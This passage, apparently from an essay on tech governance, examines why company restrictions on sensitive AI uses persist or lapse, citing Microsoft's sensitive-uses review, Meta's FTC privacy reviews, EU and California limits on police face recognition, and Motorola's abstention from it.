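Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, which began in 2019, outlasted the company's ethics and society team. It continued through the 2023 layoffs, the company's turn to generative AI and a rewrite of its standard. The review probably survived because it was required and so did not depend on one team's ability to persuade others. Microsoft has counted more than 1,900 submissions, which shows that the review is still in use, but not whether reviewers are as strict as they were in 2019.

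Laws can keep a restriction in place when a company's priorities change, but their effect depends on what they require. Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review the privacy risks of product updates. That obligation has stayed in force through several changes of strategy, but it did not stop Meta from planning to automate most of its risk assessments. Meta said its products in the European Union would keep a separate review process.

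A company can't remove a legal ban on a particular use by changing its own principles. The EU prohibits police from scanning faces in public in real time, with exceptions for serious crimes such as kidnapping and terrorism. The ban doesn't apply in Britain, which has left the EU. Police there made 1,300 arrests with the technology in two years, according to the Associated Press. Laws can also expire. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, passed in 2019, lapsed at the start of 2023.

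Customers can also make a commitment last by checking that the developer honors it. The Dutch buyers' reviews preserved Microsoft's limit on keeping Copilot's diagnostic data but did not expand the concession.

Engineering can make a reversal slower and more expensive. When Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021, it said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. A later manager could not restore that system by changing a setting. But Meta could still build new systems, and in 2024 it began testing face recognition again to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces.

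Some restrictions depend only on a company's choice. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, told the Associated Press in December 2025 that it could add face recognition to its cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively. Motorola did not rule out doing so later, and it would lose more sales by abstaining if the Edmonton trial led to a product that police wanted to buy.
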